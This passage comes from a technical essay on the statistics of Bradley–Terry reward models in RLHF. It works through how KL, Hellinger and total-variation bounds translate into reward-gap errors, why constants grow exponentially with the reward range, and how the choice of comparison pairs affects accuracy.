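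KL = m(1 − σ(m)) + ln(1 + exp(−2m)) − ln(1 + exp(−m)).

The two logarithms together are negative, and 1 − σ(m) is less than exp(−m), so the divergence is less than m · exp(−m). At m = 20, for example, the gap error is 20 and the divergence is about 0.00000004 nats. If a divergence of at most δ guaranteed a gap error of at most some finite B, we could choose m larger than B and large enough that m · exp(−m) is below δ. The divergence would then be below δ, but the gap error would be m, which exceeds B. So no bound on the gap error can depend on the KL divergence alone.

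In this proof, the true gap has to grow along with the learned one. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) shows that if the true rewards stay fixed, the KL divergence goes to infinity whenever a learned gap does. So for any fixed set of true rewards, a small enough divergence forces the learned gaps to be accurate. How small it must be depends on the true gaps, which are unknown.

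The exact form of the remainder shows how much a limit on the true gap achieves by itself. The derivative of ln σ'(t) is 1 − 2σ(t), which lies between −1 and 1. The curvature can therefore shrink by at most a factor of exp(1) per unit of gap, so σ'(s) ≥ σ'(u) · exp(−|s − u|). Putting this into the integral gives

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ σ'(u) · (|e| − 1 + exp(−|e|)).

This bound holds for any learned gap, but it is weaker when e is large because its right-hand side then grows in proportion to |e| instead of e². At a divergence of 0.01 nats, the gap error is at most 2.4 if the true gap is at most 5, but it may reach 221 if the true gap can be as large as 10.

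Limiting only the learned gap doesn't work as well. With the learned gap fixed at 10, the divergence stays below 0.00005 nats however large the true gap becomes. This is a problem in practice because a developer can clip a reward model's outputs but can't control how consistently people choose, so the gap bound R is partly an assumption about people.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance

For total variation, the mean value theorem adds a lower bound to the upper bound of |e|/4 from the introduction. Since q − p = σ'(ξ)e for some ξ between u and v (usually not the same ξ as before),

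σ'(R)|e| ≤ |p − q| ≤ |e|/4,

where the left side again needs both gaps within R. Squaring the left side gives e² ≤ κ²(p − q)². The constant is κ², where the KL bound has 2κ.

The proof for the squared Hellinger distance H² is geometric. Each choice distribution can be plotted as the point (√p, √(1 − p)), which lies on a quarter of the unit circle because p + (1 − p) = 1. The straight-line distance between the points for p and q is √2 · H, since H² is defined as half the square of that distance.

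Now measure the distance along the circle instead. Let φ be the angle for which sin φ = √p and cos φ = √(1 − p). Its tangent is √(p/(1 − p)) = exp(u/2), so φ = arctan(exp(u/2)). Differentiating gives

dφ/du = ½ · exp(u/2)/(1 + exp(u)) = ½√σ'(u).

On a unit circle, arc length equals angle, so moving from u to v covers an arc of at least ½√σ'(R) · |e| when both gaps are within R. The arc can be longer than the straight line, but not by much on a quarter circle. The ratio is greatest for the full quarter, where the arc is π/2 and the straight line √2. The arc is thus at most π/(2√2) times √2 · H, or πH/2. Combining the two estimates gives ½√σ'(R) · |e| ≤ πH/2, and so

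e² ≤ π²H²/σ'(R) = π²κH².

For gaps of 1 and 2, H² is 0.0185 and this bound gives e² ≤ 1.74, while the true value of e² is 1. H² also has an upper bound in terms of e². The straight line is no longer than the arc, and the arc is at most |e|/4 long, so H² ≤ e²/32 for any two gaps.

The Hellinger version is useful because standard theorems about maximum likelihood bound the Hellinger distance. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) treats fitting a reward as choosing among preference distributions, takes a known Hellinger bound for that problem, and converts it into a bound on reward error. Its true rewards lie between 0 and a maximum, so true gaps cannot exceed that maximum, but the conversion allows a range twice as large. A larger range can make the result much looser. In the bound above, raising R from 5 to 10 multiplies the constant by about 146.

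### The detour through probabilities

Many proofs reach the reward error in two steps. Pinsker's inequality turns a small KL divergence into a small error in probability, and the mean value theorem turns that into a small gap error. Written out, 2(p − q)² ≤ KL and σ'(R)|e| ≤ |p − q|, so

e² ≤ KL(p ‖ q)/(2σ'(R)²) = ½κ² · KL(p ‖ q).

This bound is valid but κ/4 times looser than the direct one, a factor of 1.3 at R = 1, about 38 at R = 5 and about 5,500 at R = 10. The loss occurs in the first step, where Pinsker's inequality discards the extra weight that KL divergence gives to errors in probabilities near 0 and 1. The flatness of the sigmoid then loosens the bound a second time when the proof converts probabilities into gaps.

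*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* also converts an error in probabilities into an error in rewards, starting from the difference between the square roots of the probabilities. Because the slope of the log-odds grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, the paper concludes that annotators should compare responses whose rewards are relatively close. This advice is reasonable under either proof, since the curvature is greatest for close pairs. But the two-step calculation itself creates some of the apparent difficulty.

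*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides an example whose constant we can check. It proves that a policy optimised directly against the estimated reward can perform well without any added bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so R = 1. The paper first shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared errors in the predicted preference probabilities on the training pairs sum to at most ln(N/δ), where N is the number of candidate functions. The proof goes from Hellinger distance to total variation, and defines squared Hellinger distance without the factor of one half. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) closely follows the same argument.

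Lemma 5 of Wu and colleagues then converts probabilities into gaps, but it leaves a factor unsquared. For gaps between −1 and 1, the slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/(2 · exp(1)), or about 1/5.4, as the lemma correctly states. Each gap error is therefore at most about 5.4 times the corresponding probability error, so the sum of squared gap errors is at most (2 · exp(1))², or about 29.6, times the sum of squared probability errors. The lemma gives this multiple as 5.4.

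The printed inequality fails for every nonzero gap error. An error in probability is at most a quarter of the gap error, so the squared gap error is at least 16 times the squared probability error. For example, gaps of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.731, whose squared difference is 0.053. Multiplying by 5.4 gives 0.29, which is less than the squared gap error of 1. Multiplying by 29.6 gives 1.58, which is a valid bound.

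The mistake changes the constants in later results but not their form. Correcting it, with the rest of the argument unchanged, raises the constant in the paper's bound on the mean squared gap error from 16.3 to about 61, and raises the number of comparisons its offline theorem requires by the same factor of about 3.7. The error still falls in proportion to one over the number of comparisons. With rewards limited to a range this small, going through probabilities barely loosens the bound. The constant is 25.9 that way with the exact slope, compared with 25.1 when going directly from the paper's Hellinger distance to the gap.

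Working with probabilities is better for some questions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to an agent that picks among several actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their rewards. It bounds the true reward lost by taking the action that the learned reward ranks highest. That action has a predicted probability of at least one over the number of actions, so the calculation avoids probabilities near zero and the bound doesn't require a limit on the rewards.

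Suppose a reward model ranks two responses the wrong way round, and the KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences is 0.01 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the predicted probability is off by at most 0.071. Since the prediction is on the wrong side of one half, the true probability that the better response is preferred is at most 0.571, and the true reward gap is at most 0.28. A small divergence therefore rules out ranking a clearly better response below a clearly worse one, even if rewards are unbounded. But the model could still predict a reward gap of 100 when the true gap is 10.

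### From one pair to a data set

A developer doesn't know the divergence of each pair, only something about the average. If every gap that occurs in the comparisons is within R, we can average both sides of the two-sided bound over the comparison distribution. Writing ε for the excess cross-entropy, which equals the average KL divergence,

4ε^(1/2)·√2/2 is never more than the root-mean-square gap error, and that error is at most √(2κε).

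In squared form, this is simply

8ε ≤ mean of e² ≤ 2κε.

The proof also needs the loss to be convex, and the identity between excess loss and average divergence can hold without convexity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows four answers: prefer the first option, prefer the second, call them equal, or call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. The excess loss is still the average KL divergence between true and predicted answers. But the paper proves that with two or more objectives, any model that treats strongly conflicting options as incomparable has a loss that is not convex in the reward differences for at least one answer, so the Taylor argument has no positive curvature to rely on.

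A fixed noise scale is just as necessary. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model that gives each response an average reward and a standard deviation. Choices determine the gaps between rewards only relative to the noise, so the divergence can be zero while the gaps are wrong, even in a bounded range. To fix this, they add labels that record whether a response's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For bounded functions, they prove that the excess loss on these labels is at least a positive constant times the combined squared error of the average reward and the logarithm of the standard deviation. The constant depends on the bound and the thresholds. Because the thresholds are fixed points on the reward scale, this result bounds the error in the rewards themselves as well as in the gaps between them.

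For the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the table gives the largest root-mean-square gap error that each proof allows when the excess cross-entropy is 0.01 nats.

| Gap bound R | Strongest preference allowed | κ | Direct KL bound | Through Hellinger distance | Through Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
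| 7 | 99.91% | 1,099 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 78 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 21 | 33 | 1,558 |

The Hellinger column uses KL ≥ 2H² to convert the excess loss into a bound on Hellinger distance. Two reward gaps of magnitude at most R can differ by at most 2R, so any entry above 2R is vacuous. The direct bound becomes vacuous at R = 10, where it allows an error of 21 but the largest possible error is 20. The bound from Pinsker's inequality is already vacuous at R = 5.

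An excess of 0.01 nats would be a good result for a reward model, since the entropy of people's choices is often around 0.5 nats. At R = 2, an excess this small guarantees fairly accurate gaps. At R = 5, it guarantees only that the error is at most 1.7, which is about as large as the typical true gap suggested by the agreement rate of InstructGPT's contractors. To guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 1, the excess must be at most 0.052 nats at R = 2, 0.0033 at R = 5 and 0.000023 at R = 10.

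The direct bound overstates the possible error because it uses the smallest curvature for the whole distance between the true and learned gaps, although the curvature is that small only at the edge of the range. For a single pair with R = 10 and a divergence of 0.01 nats, the worst case is a true gap of 10 and a learned gap of about 4.6. The error is then 5.4, which is still serious but much less than the vacuous bound of 21. Whether any proof can avoid the exponential growth of κ is a separate question. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), for instance, restricts one step of its argument to gaps between −0.5 and 1.5, where the slope is at least 0.149.

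The bound also assumes that every pair in a data set could have the largest gap. Suppose that 99% of the comparisons have true and learned gaps within 2, and the other 1% have gaps of up to 10. With an excess of 0.01 nats, the common pairs contribute at most 0.19 to the mean squared gap error. The rare pairs contribute at most 4, because their squared errors cannot exceed 400 and they make up 1% of the data. The root-mean-square error is therefore at most about 2, and nearly all of it could come from the rare pairs. Estimating how often people are nearly unanimous would thus improve the guarantee considerably, without any change to the reward model.

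How often that happens depends partly on how developers build the data. In one design that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses, the preferred response is the best of N samples and the rejected one is a separate random sample. If each response is rare, a response that beats a fraction F of the samples has a Bradley–Terry reward of (N − 1) ln F, up to a constant. The gap between the best response and a median one is (N − 1) ln 2, which is 4.9 for N = 8 and 10.4 for N = 16. Going from 8 to 16 samples moves the data set from a row of the table where the direct bound is informative to one where it is vacuous, even on the pairs in the data.

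## Must the bound grow exponentially with the range of rewards?

Even rewards between −5 and 5 allow gaps of up to 10. At R = 10, the factor κ in the bound on squared gap errors is 22,028, and each further unit of R multiplies κ by about 2.7. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses the same range to show how large κ gets, though it defines κ over the true gaps alone.

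Whether the bound needs such a large constant depends on what the developer wants. Recovering every reward gap can take exponentially many comparisons with any method, because people's choices can reveal so little about the gaps. Finding a good response doesn't have to take that many, so for that goal the large constant could come from a weak proof.

### Recovering every gap

Suppose there are only two responses, and the true reward gap between them is either 10 or 9. People who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons if the gap is 10, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. We can estimate the gap only from how often they pick the worse response. The KL divergence between the two choice distributions is 0.0000326 nats, so one nat of evidence takes about 30,700 comparisons.

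A two-point argument turns this into a limit on every possible method. Let P be the distribution of n independent labels when the gap is 10, and Q their distribution when the gap is 9. A method reads the labels and names one of the two gaps. Its probability of wrongly naming 9 under P, plus its probability of wrongly naming 10 under Q, is at least 1 minus the total variation between P and Q. The KL divergence between P and Q is n times the divergence for one label, and Pinsker's inequality holds for whole data sets too, so

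sum of the two error probabilities ≥ 1 − √(n · KL/2).

If each error probability is at most 5%, the left side is at most 0.1, so n must be at least 1.62/KL, or about 49,700. A method that estimates the gap to within less than half a unit with 95% probability could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 9, so it needs at least that many comparisons.

| Gaps to tell apart | How often people pick the worse response | KL per comparison (nats) | Comparisons needed, at least (rounded) |
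|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 27% and 50% | 0.11 | 15 |
| 2 and 1 | 12% and 27% | 0.067 | 25 |
| 5 and 4 | 0.67% and 1.8% | 0.0047 | 340 |
| 7 and 6 | 0.09% and 0.25% | 0.00065 | 2,500 |
| 10 and 9 | 0.005% and 0.012% | 0.000033 | 50,000 |

For gaps of R and R − 1, the divergence is half the curvature at some point between them, so the divergence is at most ½exp(1 − R). The number of comparisons needed is therefore at least 3.24 · exp(R − 1). This holds for any loss or estimator, because the argument does not depend on either.

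Comparisons with intermediate responses can avoid this problem, though. Suppose nine other responses lie between the two, with rewards spaced one unit apart, and people compare only neighbours. In large samples, the variance of an estimated gap is about 1 divided by the product of the number of comparisons and the curvature. Splitting n comparisons evenly over the ten steps and adding the ten estimates gives a variance of about 509/n, against 22,028/n for direct comparisons. The chain therefore needs about one forty-third as many labels for the same variance. But the data must contain such intermediate responses, and errors from any failure of the Bradley–Terry model also add up along the chain.

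### Finding a good response

A developer who only wants to pick the better of two responses needs to know only the sign of the reward gap. The sign is easiest to get right when the gap is large, which is also when its size is hardest to measure. When the gap is 10, a single comparison gives the right sign 99.995% of the time.

Choosing among several good responses is harder, and the difficulty depends on what people compare them with. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards 10, 9 and 0. A beats C 99.995% of the time and B beats C 99.988% of the time, so telling A from B by how often each beats C takes tens of thousands of comparisons. But A beats B 73% of the time, so a majority vote over 11 direct comparisons picks A with 95% probability. The sigmoid is steep when two responses have nearly equal rewards, and a learner that keeps improving will end up comparing such responses.

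Many guarantees do not use this. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on published guarantees for two methods, one that learns from a fixed data set and an online one that collects comparisons as it learns. For true rewards between 0 and M, both guarantees contain the factor exp(2M). In the online method, learned rewards can lie anywhere between −M and M, so learned gaps can reach 2M, and exp(2M) is roughly κ. The average regret in the online guarantee falls only as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed for a given regret grows at least as fast as exp(4M). The paper also gives a way to reuse existing reward models so that long-run regret does not depend on the usual measures of complexity, but the theorem behind it still contains exp(2M).

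### Raising the opponent step by step

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* attributes the exponential factor to how responses are paired for comparison. Several earlier methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. As the current policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison, so the results no longer show which of its responses are best.

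The paper's method, SE-POPO, works in stages. In each stage, a fixed policy called the sampler writes the second response in every comparison. Training fits the labels and adds a bonus for reward functions whose best policy would often beat the sampler. Earlier methods gave the bonus for a high estimated reward instead. Because SE-POPO's bonus is a probability, the analysis of a stage doesn't divide by the slope of the sigmoid, and its bound on lost win probability doesn't contain R_max, the largest true gap.

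The developer wants reward, however, and not win probability, so the proof still needs a conversion. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the policy's response and y′ the sampler's. If the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

The proof uses the fact that y beats y′ with probability at most 0.731. If y* beats y′ with probability above 0.8, the two probabilities differ by more than 1/20, and the inequality holds because no reward gap exceeds R_max. The same reasoning applies if y beats y′ with probability below 0.45, since y* beats y′ at least half the time. In the remaining case, both reward gaps lie in an interval around zero where the sigmoid's slope is at least 0.149, so the difference between the gaps is at most a constant times the difference between the probabilities.

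The initial sampler may be poor, in which case the condition on y and y′ fails for many prompts. But wherever it fails, y is already better than y′ by more than one unit of reward. SE-POPO therefore uses the output of each stage as the sampler for the next. On all but a small fraction of prompts, each stage either raises the reward by one unit or ends close to the best response, so about R_max stages are enough.

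The final guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's average reward is within ε of the best possible after

d · R_max⁷ · ln(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, up to constants and logarithms, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the dimension of the preference model. Each stage costs a sixth power of R_max, and the number of stages supplies the seventh. This is a polynomial, but a steep one. It stays above exp(R_max) until R_max reaches about 21. The gain is clear only because the earlier guarantees grow much faster than κ itself.

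The assumptions are strong. One of the candidate reward functions must be exactly right. The penalty β must shrink faster than one over the square root of the length of a stage, so the result concerns reward alone, not the usual objective with a fixed penalty. The main theorem also assumes that the preference probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. This fits poorly with the Bradley–Terry model, where the preference probability is the sigmoid of a reward gap and generally isn't linear in the features that the reward is linear in. An appendix replaces linearity with a general measure of complexity, but it doesn't bound how this measure grows with R_max, so the measure could reintroduce an exponential factor.

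The paper's experiments test the mechanism more than the theorem, because the version tested simplifies the bonus and takes both responses from the current policy, so it doesn't hold the sampler fixed over long stages. The experiments used three rounds of fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model in place of human annotators. The win rate on held-out prompts was 73.3%, slightly above the 72.4% for DPO repeated with fresh data.

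A separate, more informative comparison kept the DPO loss and drew the second response from either the current policy or the initial one. After two rounds, the win rates against the initial model were almost the same, at 87.0% with the current policy as opponent and 86.8% with the initial one, but the average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. The win rate against a weak opponent did not reflect most of the improvement, as we would expect from the flat part of the sigmoid.

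### Curvature at the optimum

Ben Yahmed and colleagues get a sharper result in a simpler setting, the dueling bandit, which has no prompts. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two options and sees which one a person prefers. The regret of a round is the best option's reward minus the average reward of the two chosen.

When regret is counted this way, the two options in a round with regret ρ fall short of the best by 2ρ in total, so the gap between them is at most 2ρ. A low-regret round therefore compares nearly equal options, where the sigmoid is steep. At the optimum, the learner compares the best option with itself, so the gap is zero and the curvature is 1/4 however wide the range of rewards.

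Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the past choices nearly as well as the best fit does. It then picks the pair of options with the highest total of their two estimated rewards plus a bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement within the set about the difference in reward between the two options. Pairing an option with itself gets no bonus because that difference is always zero, so early in learning the bonus pushes GINOP towards informative comparisons.

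Up to constants and logarithms, the total regret over T rounds is at most

√(4 · T · D · L) + κ · D² · L.

The 4 is one divided by the curvature at the optimum. L is the logarithm of the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class, and D is a new measure that the paper calls the locally sensitive eluder dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each new pair, some reward function predicts the choices on all earlier pairs well but has a large gap error on the new one. The definition multiplies the squared gap error by the curvature at the true gap, so errors on lopsided pairs count for little. Under older definitions without this weighting, the dimension itself grows with κ.

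The proof shows why κ does not appear in the first term. The regret of each round is at most the disagreement about the chosen pair. Summing over rounds and replacing the curvature at each pair with the curvature at the optimum gives regret ≤ a + b · √regret. The correction term contains the square root of the regret because only rounds with high regret can involve large gaps. Solving for the regret gives regret ≤ 2a + b², where κ appears only in b².

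For a reward that is linear in d features, the bound becomes 2d√T + κd³, again up to constants and logarithms. The first term matches a known lower bound of order d√T, so no algorithm can improve on that term beyond constants and logarithms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as observing rewards directly.

That conclusion applies to the long run, which can be very long. If d = 10 and gaps are as large as 10, the second term is 22 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Since a round's regret can't exceed 10, the bound is vacuous for the first 2.2 million comparisons, and the first term doesn't overtake the second until about 1.2 trillion comparisons. The algorithm may do better than its guarantee. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than every competitor except a multi-phase method for kernel-based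 rewards, which had similar regret and whose guarantee also avoids κ in the leading term.

GINOP's guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, bounded rewards and a reward class that contains the true reward. It also assumes that the learner can request a comparison of any pair, which is impossible with a fixed data set. GINOP must also compute the disagreement in every round, and nobody has an efficient way to do this for general classes of reward functions.

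The distinction between curvature at the optimum and the worst curvature comes from research on logistic bandits, where a learner picks one option and sees "yes" with probability σ(reward). Ben Yahmed and colleagues recount that early analyses had regret of order κ√T, and that Faury and others reduced it to √(T/κ) in work that began in 2020. A large κ helps there because regret usually means lost probability of a "yes", and if the best option gets a "yes" almost every time, a small error in its reward loses almost no probability. With preferences, the developer cares about reward and the optimum lies at a gap of zero, so κ does not affect the leading term.

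### When only one of the two gaps can be large

Even for a fixed set of comparisons, κ can be much too pessimistic, because it assumes that the true and the learned gap are both free to reach R. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give each gap its own limit. If the true gap is at most a in absolute value and the learned gap at most b, then

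|p − q| ≥ |e| / (5.09 · max(|b − a|, 1) · exp(min(a, b))).

Only the smaller limit appears in the exponent, and the larger one appears in a linear factor. The inequality also holds if the two gaps are swapped.

Suppose people's true gaps never exceed 2, but the reward model's gaps can reach 10. The ordinary bound has to use R = 10, so |e| ≤ 22,028 · |p − q|. The refined constant is 5.09 · 8 · exp(2), or about 301. If a predicted probability is off by 0.001, the ordinary bound allows a gap error of 22, although the two limits already cap the error at 12. The refined bound allows 0.30. The largest possible ratio of gap error to probability error is 67, reached when the true gap is 2 and the learned gap is 10, so the refined constant is still about 4.5 times larger than necessary. When both limits are 10, the refined constant is about 112,000, roughly five times the ordinary constant κ.

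A similar gain is available for KL divergence when the true gaps are the small ones. The lower bound that uses only the curvature at the true gap leads to

e² ≤ (2 + a + b) · KL(p ‖ q)/σ'(a).

With a = 2 and b = 10, the constant is 133 instead of 44,056. An excess cross-entropy of 0.01 nats then limits the root-mean-square gap error to 1.2, compared with 21 under the ordinary bound. Good evidence that people are rarely near-unanimous therefore improves the bound far more than a tight cap on the reward model's outputs does.

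Kim and colleagues need the inequality to analyse DPO with fresh comparisons drawn from the current policy in each round. It replaces an exponential dependence on the range that the developer allows for the learned policy with a logarithmic one. The bound on the squared parameter error still grows exponentially with the range of the true gaps. If those gaps can reach G, the bound contains exp(2G), which Kim and colleagues treat as a constant in their main comparison with offline learning. The exponent is 2G rather than G because the proof goes through probabilities.

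### Clipping and normalising rewards

Since κ depends on the range of rewards, a developer might reduce κ by limiting the reward model's range. Capping the learned gaps at 5 instead of 10 lowers their constant from 22,028 to 150. If the true gaps are also below 5, the cap does no harm and the smaller constant is valid.

If the true gaps are larger than the cap, the cap introduces a bias that no amount of data removes. For a pair with a true gap of 10 and a cap of 5, the capped gap with the lowest expected loss is 5, so the gap error is 5. This error adds only 0.0064 nats to the expected cross-entropy on that pair. For a cap of c, the excess can never exceed ln(1 + exp(−c)), however large the true gap. A good validation loss is therefore no evidence that the cap was wide enough.

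The damage also depends on whether the developer limits the range during or after training. For the earlier rewards of 10, 9 and 0, clipping to the interval from 0 to 5 after training gives 5, 5 and 0, which loses the order of the two best responses. If the reward model had scored the same responses five units lower, at 5, 4 and −5, clipping would have given 5, 4 and 0 and kept the order. The result therefore depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. Limiting the range during training avoids this. If the three pairs of responses are equally common, the best-fitting rewards within a range of 5 are 5, 4.08 and 0, so the gap between the two best responses is 0.92 instead of 1.

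The capped reward still puts the poor response only 5 units below the best one, when the true gap is 10. With β = 1, the optimal policy for the capped reward makes the poor response about 150 times as likely, relative to the best one, as the optimal policy for the true reward does. Whether this matters depends on how often the reference policy would produce the poor response.

Normalising rewards, such as by dividing them by their standard deviation, doesn't reduce κ. Dividing by 5 turns a gap of 10 into a gap of 2, but people still choose the better response 99.995% of the time, so the sigmoid is as flat at that pair as before. The gap errors shrink by the same factor as the gaps, so the relative error stays the same. If the developer then treats the new gap as a Bradley–Terry gap, the predicted preference falls to 88%, which makes the reward model less accurate.

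## Do accurate predictions on the compared pairs make the rest of the reward function accurate?

The bounds so far limit the gap errors on pairs that people compared. But a reward model also scores responses that nobody compared, and those scores influence the policy too. Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, with equal true rewards. People compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. If a reward model scores both C and D too high by 5 points, its predictions for the compared pairs stay the same, and so does the cross-entropy loss. But the predicted probability that people prefer A to C falls from 0.5 to 0.007.

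More comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal the error. Rewards normally have one arbitrary constant per prompt, which is harmless. Here the data leave two constants free, one for each pair, and the difference between them affects the policy.

### When both responses are random draws

The problem disappears if both responses in every comparison are independent draws from the distribution of responses we care about, which we can call Q. Let s(y) be the reward error of response y, its learned reward minus its true reward. The gap error on a pair is then e = s(y) − s(y′), and for independent draws

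average of e² = 2 · (average of s²) − 2 · (average of s)² = 2 · Var(s).

The average of s(y)s(y′) equals the square of the average of s because the draws are independent. With many prompts, we compute the variance within each prompt and then average across prompts. The constant for each prompt doesn't affect the result, because adding it to every reward for that prompt leaves the variance unchanged.

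The mean squared gap error is therefore twice the within-prompt variance of the reward error. Since the mean squared gap error is at most 2κε by the earlier bound, where ε is the excess cross-entropy, the variance is at most κε. If no gap exceeds 2 and ε is 0.01 nats, the standard deviation of the reward error is at most 0.31.

With this design, accurate predictions make rewards accurate, at least for typical responses. A rare response, drawn one time in a thousand, could have a reward error of 4 and add only 0.016 to the variance.

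### Connectivity

Many data sets depart from this design. In the best-of-N data described earlier, for example, the preferred response comes from a different distribution than the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity for the general case, which they call connectivity. For any two reward functions f and g that the reward model could represent, take the ratio

(mean squared difference between their gaps on the compared pairs) / (within-prompt variance of f − g under Q).

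Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. If the reward model can represent the true reward, then the learned and true rewards are one possible choice of f and g, so

Var(s) ≤ (mean squared gap error on the compared pairs) / connectivity.

When both responses are drawn independently from Q, the ratio is 2 for every f and g. In the example with four responses, the ratio can be zero because the two reward functions may differ only by a constant added to the rewards of both C and D. The bound then places no limit on the error.

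### Responses as a network

The idea comes from older work on ranking. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies a fixed set of items whose scores can take any values, and treats the comparisons as a graph. In RLHF, each response to a prompt is a node, and an edge joins two responses if people compared them. The edge's weight is that pair's share of all comparisons.

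The graph's Laplacian is a matrix L with one row and one column per response. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of the edges at that response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the edge between the two responses. If s is the list of reward errors, multiplying out gives

sᵀLs = sum over pairs of (weight) · (sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

which is the mean squared gap error on the compared pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of L is zero, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no gap. Let λ₂ be the second-smallest eigenvalue. If we choose the constant so that the errors average zero, then

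sum of sᵢ² ≤ (mean squared gap error) / λ₂.

λ₂ is positive exactly when some path of comparisons joins every two responses. When no such path exists, Shah and colleagues note, the data do not determine the scores. With m responses and Q uniform over them, the connectivity of Pukdee and colleagues equals m · λ₂. The factor m appears because a variance is an average of squared errors and not their sum.

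The table shows how much the choice of pairs matters for ten responses when comparisons are spread evenly over the edges. The fourth column gives the largest possible total squared reward error for a given mean squared gap error, relative to its value when all pairs are compared. The last column, explained below, concerns the error from random labels.

| Which pairs people compare | Different pairs | λ₂ | Worst-case error | Error from label noise |
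|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 45 | 0.222 | 1 | 1 |
| One response against each of the others | 9 | 0.111 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Neighbours in a ring | 10 | 0.038 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| All pairs within two groups of five, plus one pair across | 21 | 0.014 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Neighbours in a chain | 9 | 0.011 | 20 | 3.7 |

The chain does badly because small errors can accumulate along it. If the reward model overstates every gap between neighbours by 0.3, the mean squared gap error on the compared pairs is only 0.09, but the gap between the two ends is off by 2.7, and the root-mean-square gap error over all 45 pairs is 1.3. The number of different pairs compared doesn't determine how accurate the rest of the reward function is. With the two groups, people compare 21 pairs, but only one comparison in 21 would reveal that the model scores one whole group too high.

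Shah and colleagues prove that the estimation error on the compared pairs doesn't depend on the graph, up to constants. The graph affects only how that error carries over to the scores, and the upper bound they prove on the scores' squared error is proportional to 1/λ₂. For m items and a fixed number of comparisons, the squared error summed over the items grows as m² if people compare all pairs, and at least as fast as m³ in the worst case if they compare only neighbours in a chain. In simulations, the error was lowest when people compared all pairs or compared one item with each of the others, and highest for the chain and for two groups joined by a single pair.

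The factor of 20 for the chain is a worst case over all possible errors. Error from label noise is less concentrated in the worst direction. For a related model in which annotators report a noisy number for each gap, Shah and colleagues prove that the squared error is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over all the nonzero eigenvalues. They conjecture that the same holds when annotators make choices instead. The last column of the table uses this sum, which makes the chain only 3.7 times worse than all pairs. If we know only a reward model's excess loss, we should still use the factor of 20, because training might have produced an error in the worst direction.

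### Small gaps can make up for a weak graph

The table also doesn't account for the sigmoid flattening as the reward gap grows. Suppose the ten responses have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Every comparison in the chain has a gap of 1, but if people compare all pairs, the gaps range from 1 to 9.

We can include this effect by multiplying each edge's weight by the curvature at its true gap. The second-smallest eigenvalue is then 0.0021 for the chain and at most 0.0030 for all pairs, so the advantage of comparing all pairs shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of at most 1.4.

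The worst-case bound can even be lower for the chain than for all pairs. If learned gaps overshoot true gaps by at most one unit, the gaps on the compared pairs are at most 2 in the chain and 10 with all pairs, so κ is 9.5 for the chain and 22,028 for all pairs. Dividing κ by connectivity gives 88 for the chain and 9,900 for all pairs. Paths of close comparisons can thus be better than direct comparisons, as they were earlier for two responses ten units apart.

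### When the model joins responses that people never compared

In many preference data sets, each prompt has just one pair of responses, so its graph has a single edge and every other possible response is unconnected. If the reward of each response could vary independently, the data would leave nearly all rewards undetermined. Reward models generalise only because their structure links the rewards of different responses.

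For example, a linear reward has the form w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known list of features and w is a list of weights. If z is the difference between the features of two compared responses, an error of Δw in the weights causes a gap error of Δw · z. The mean squared gap error is then ΔwᵀΣΔw, where Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons. If the features are scaled to have mean zero within each prompt, unit variance and no correlation under Q, the variance of the reward error is the sum of the squared weight errors, and connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Pukdee and colleagues show that without this scaling, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_Q^(−1/2) Σ Σ_Q^(−1/2), where Σ_Q is the covariance of the features under Q.

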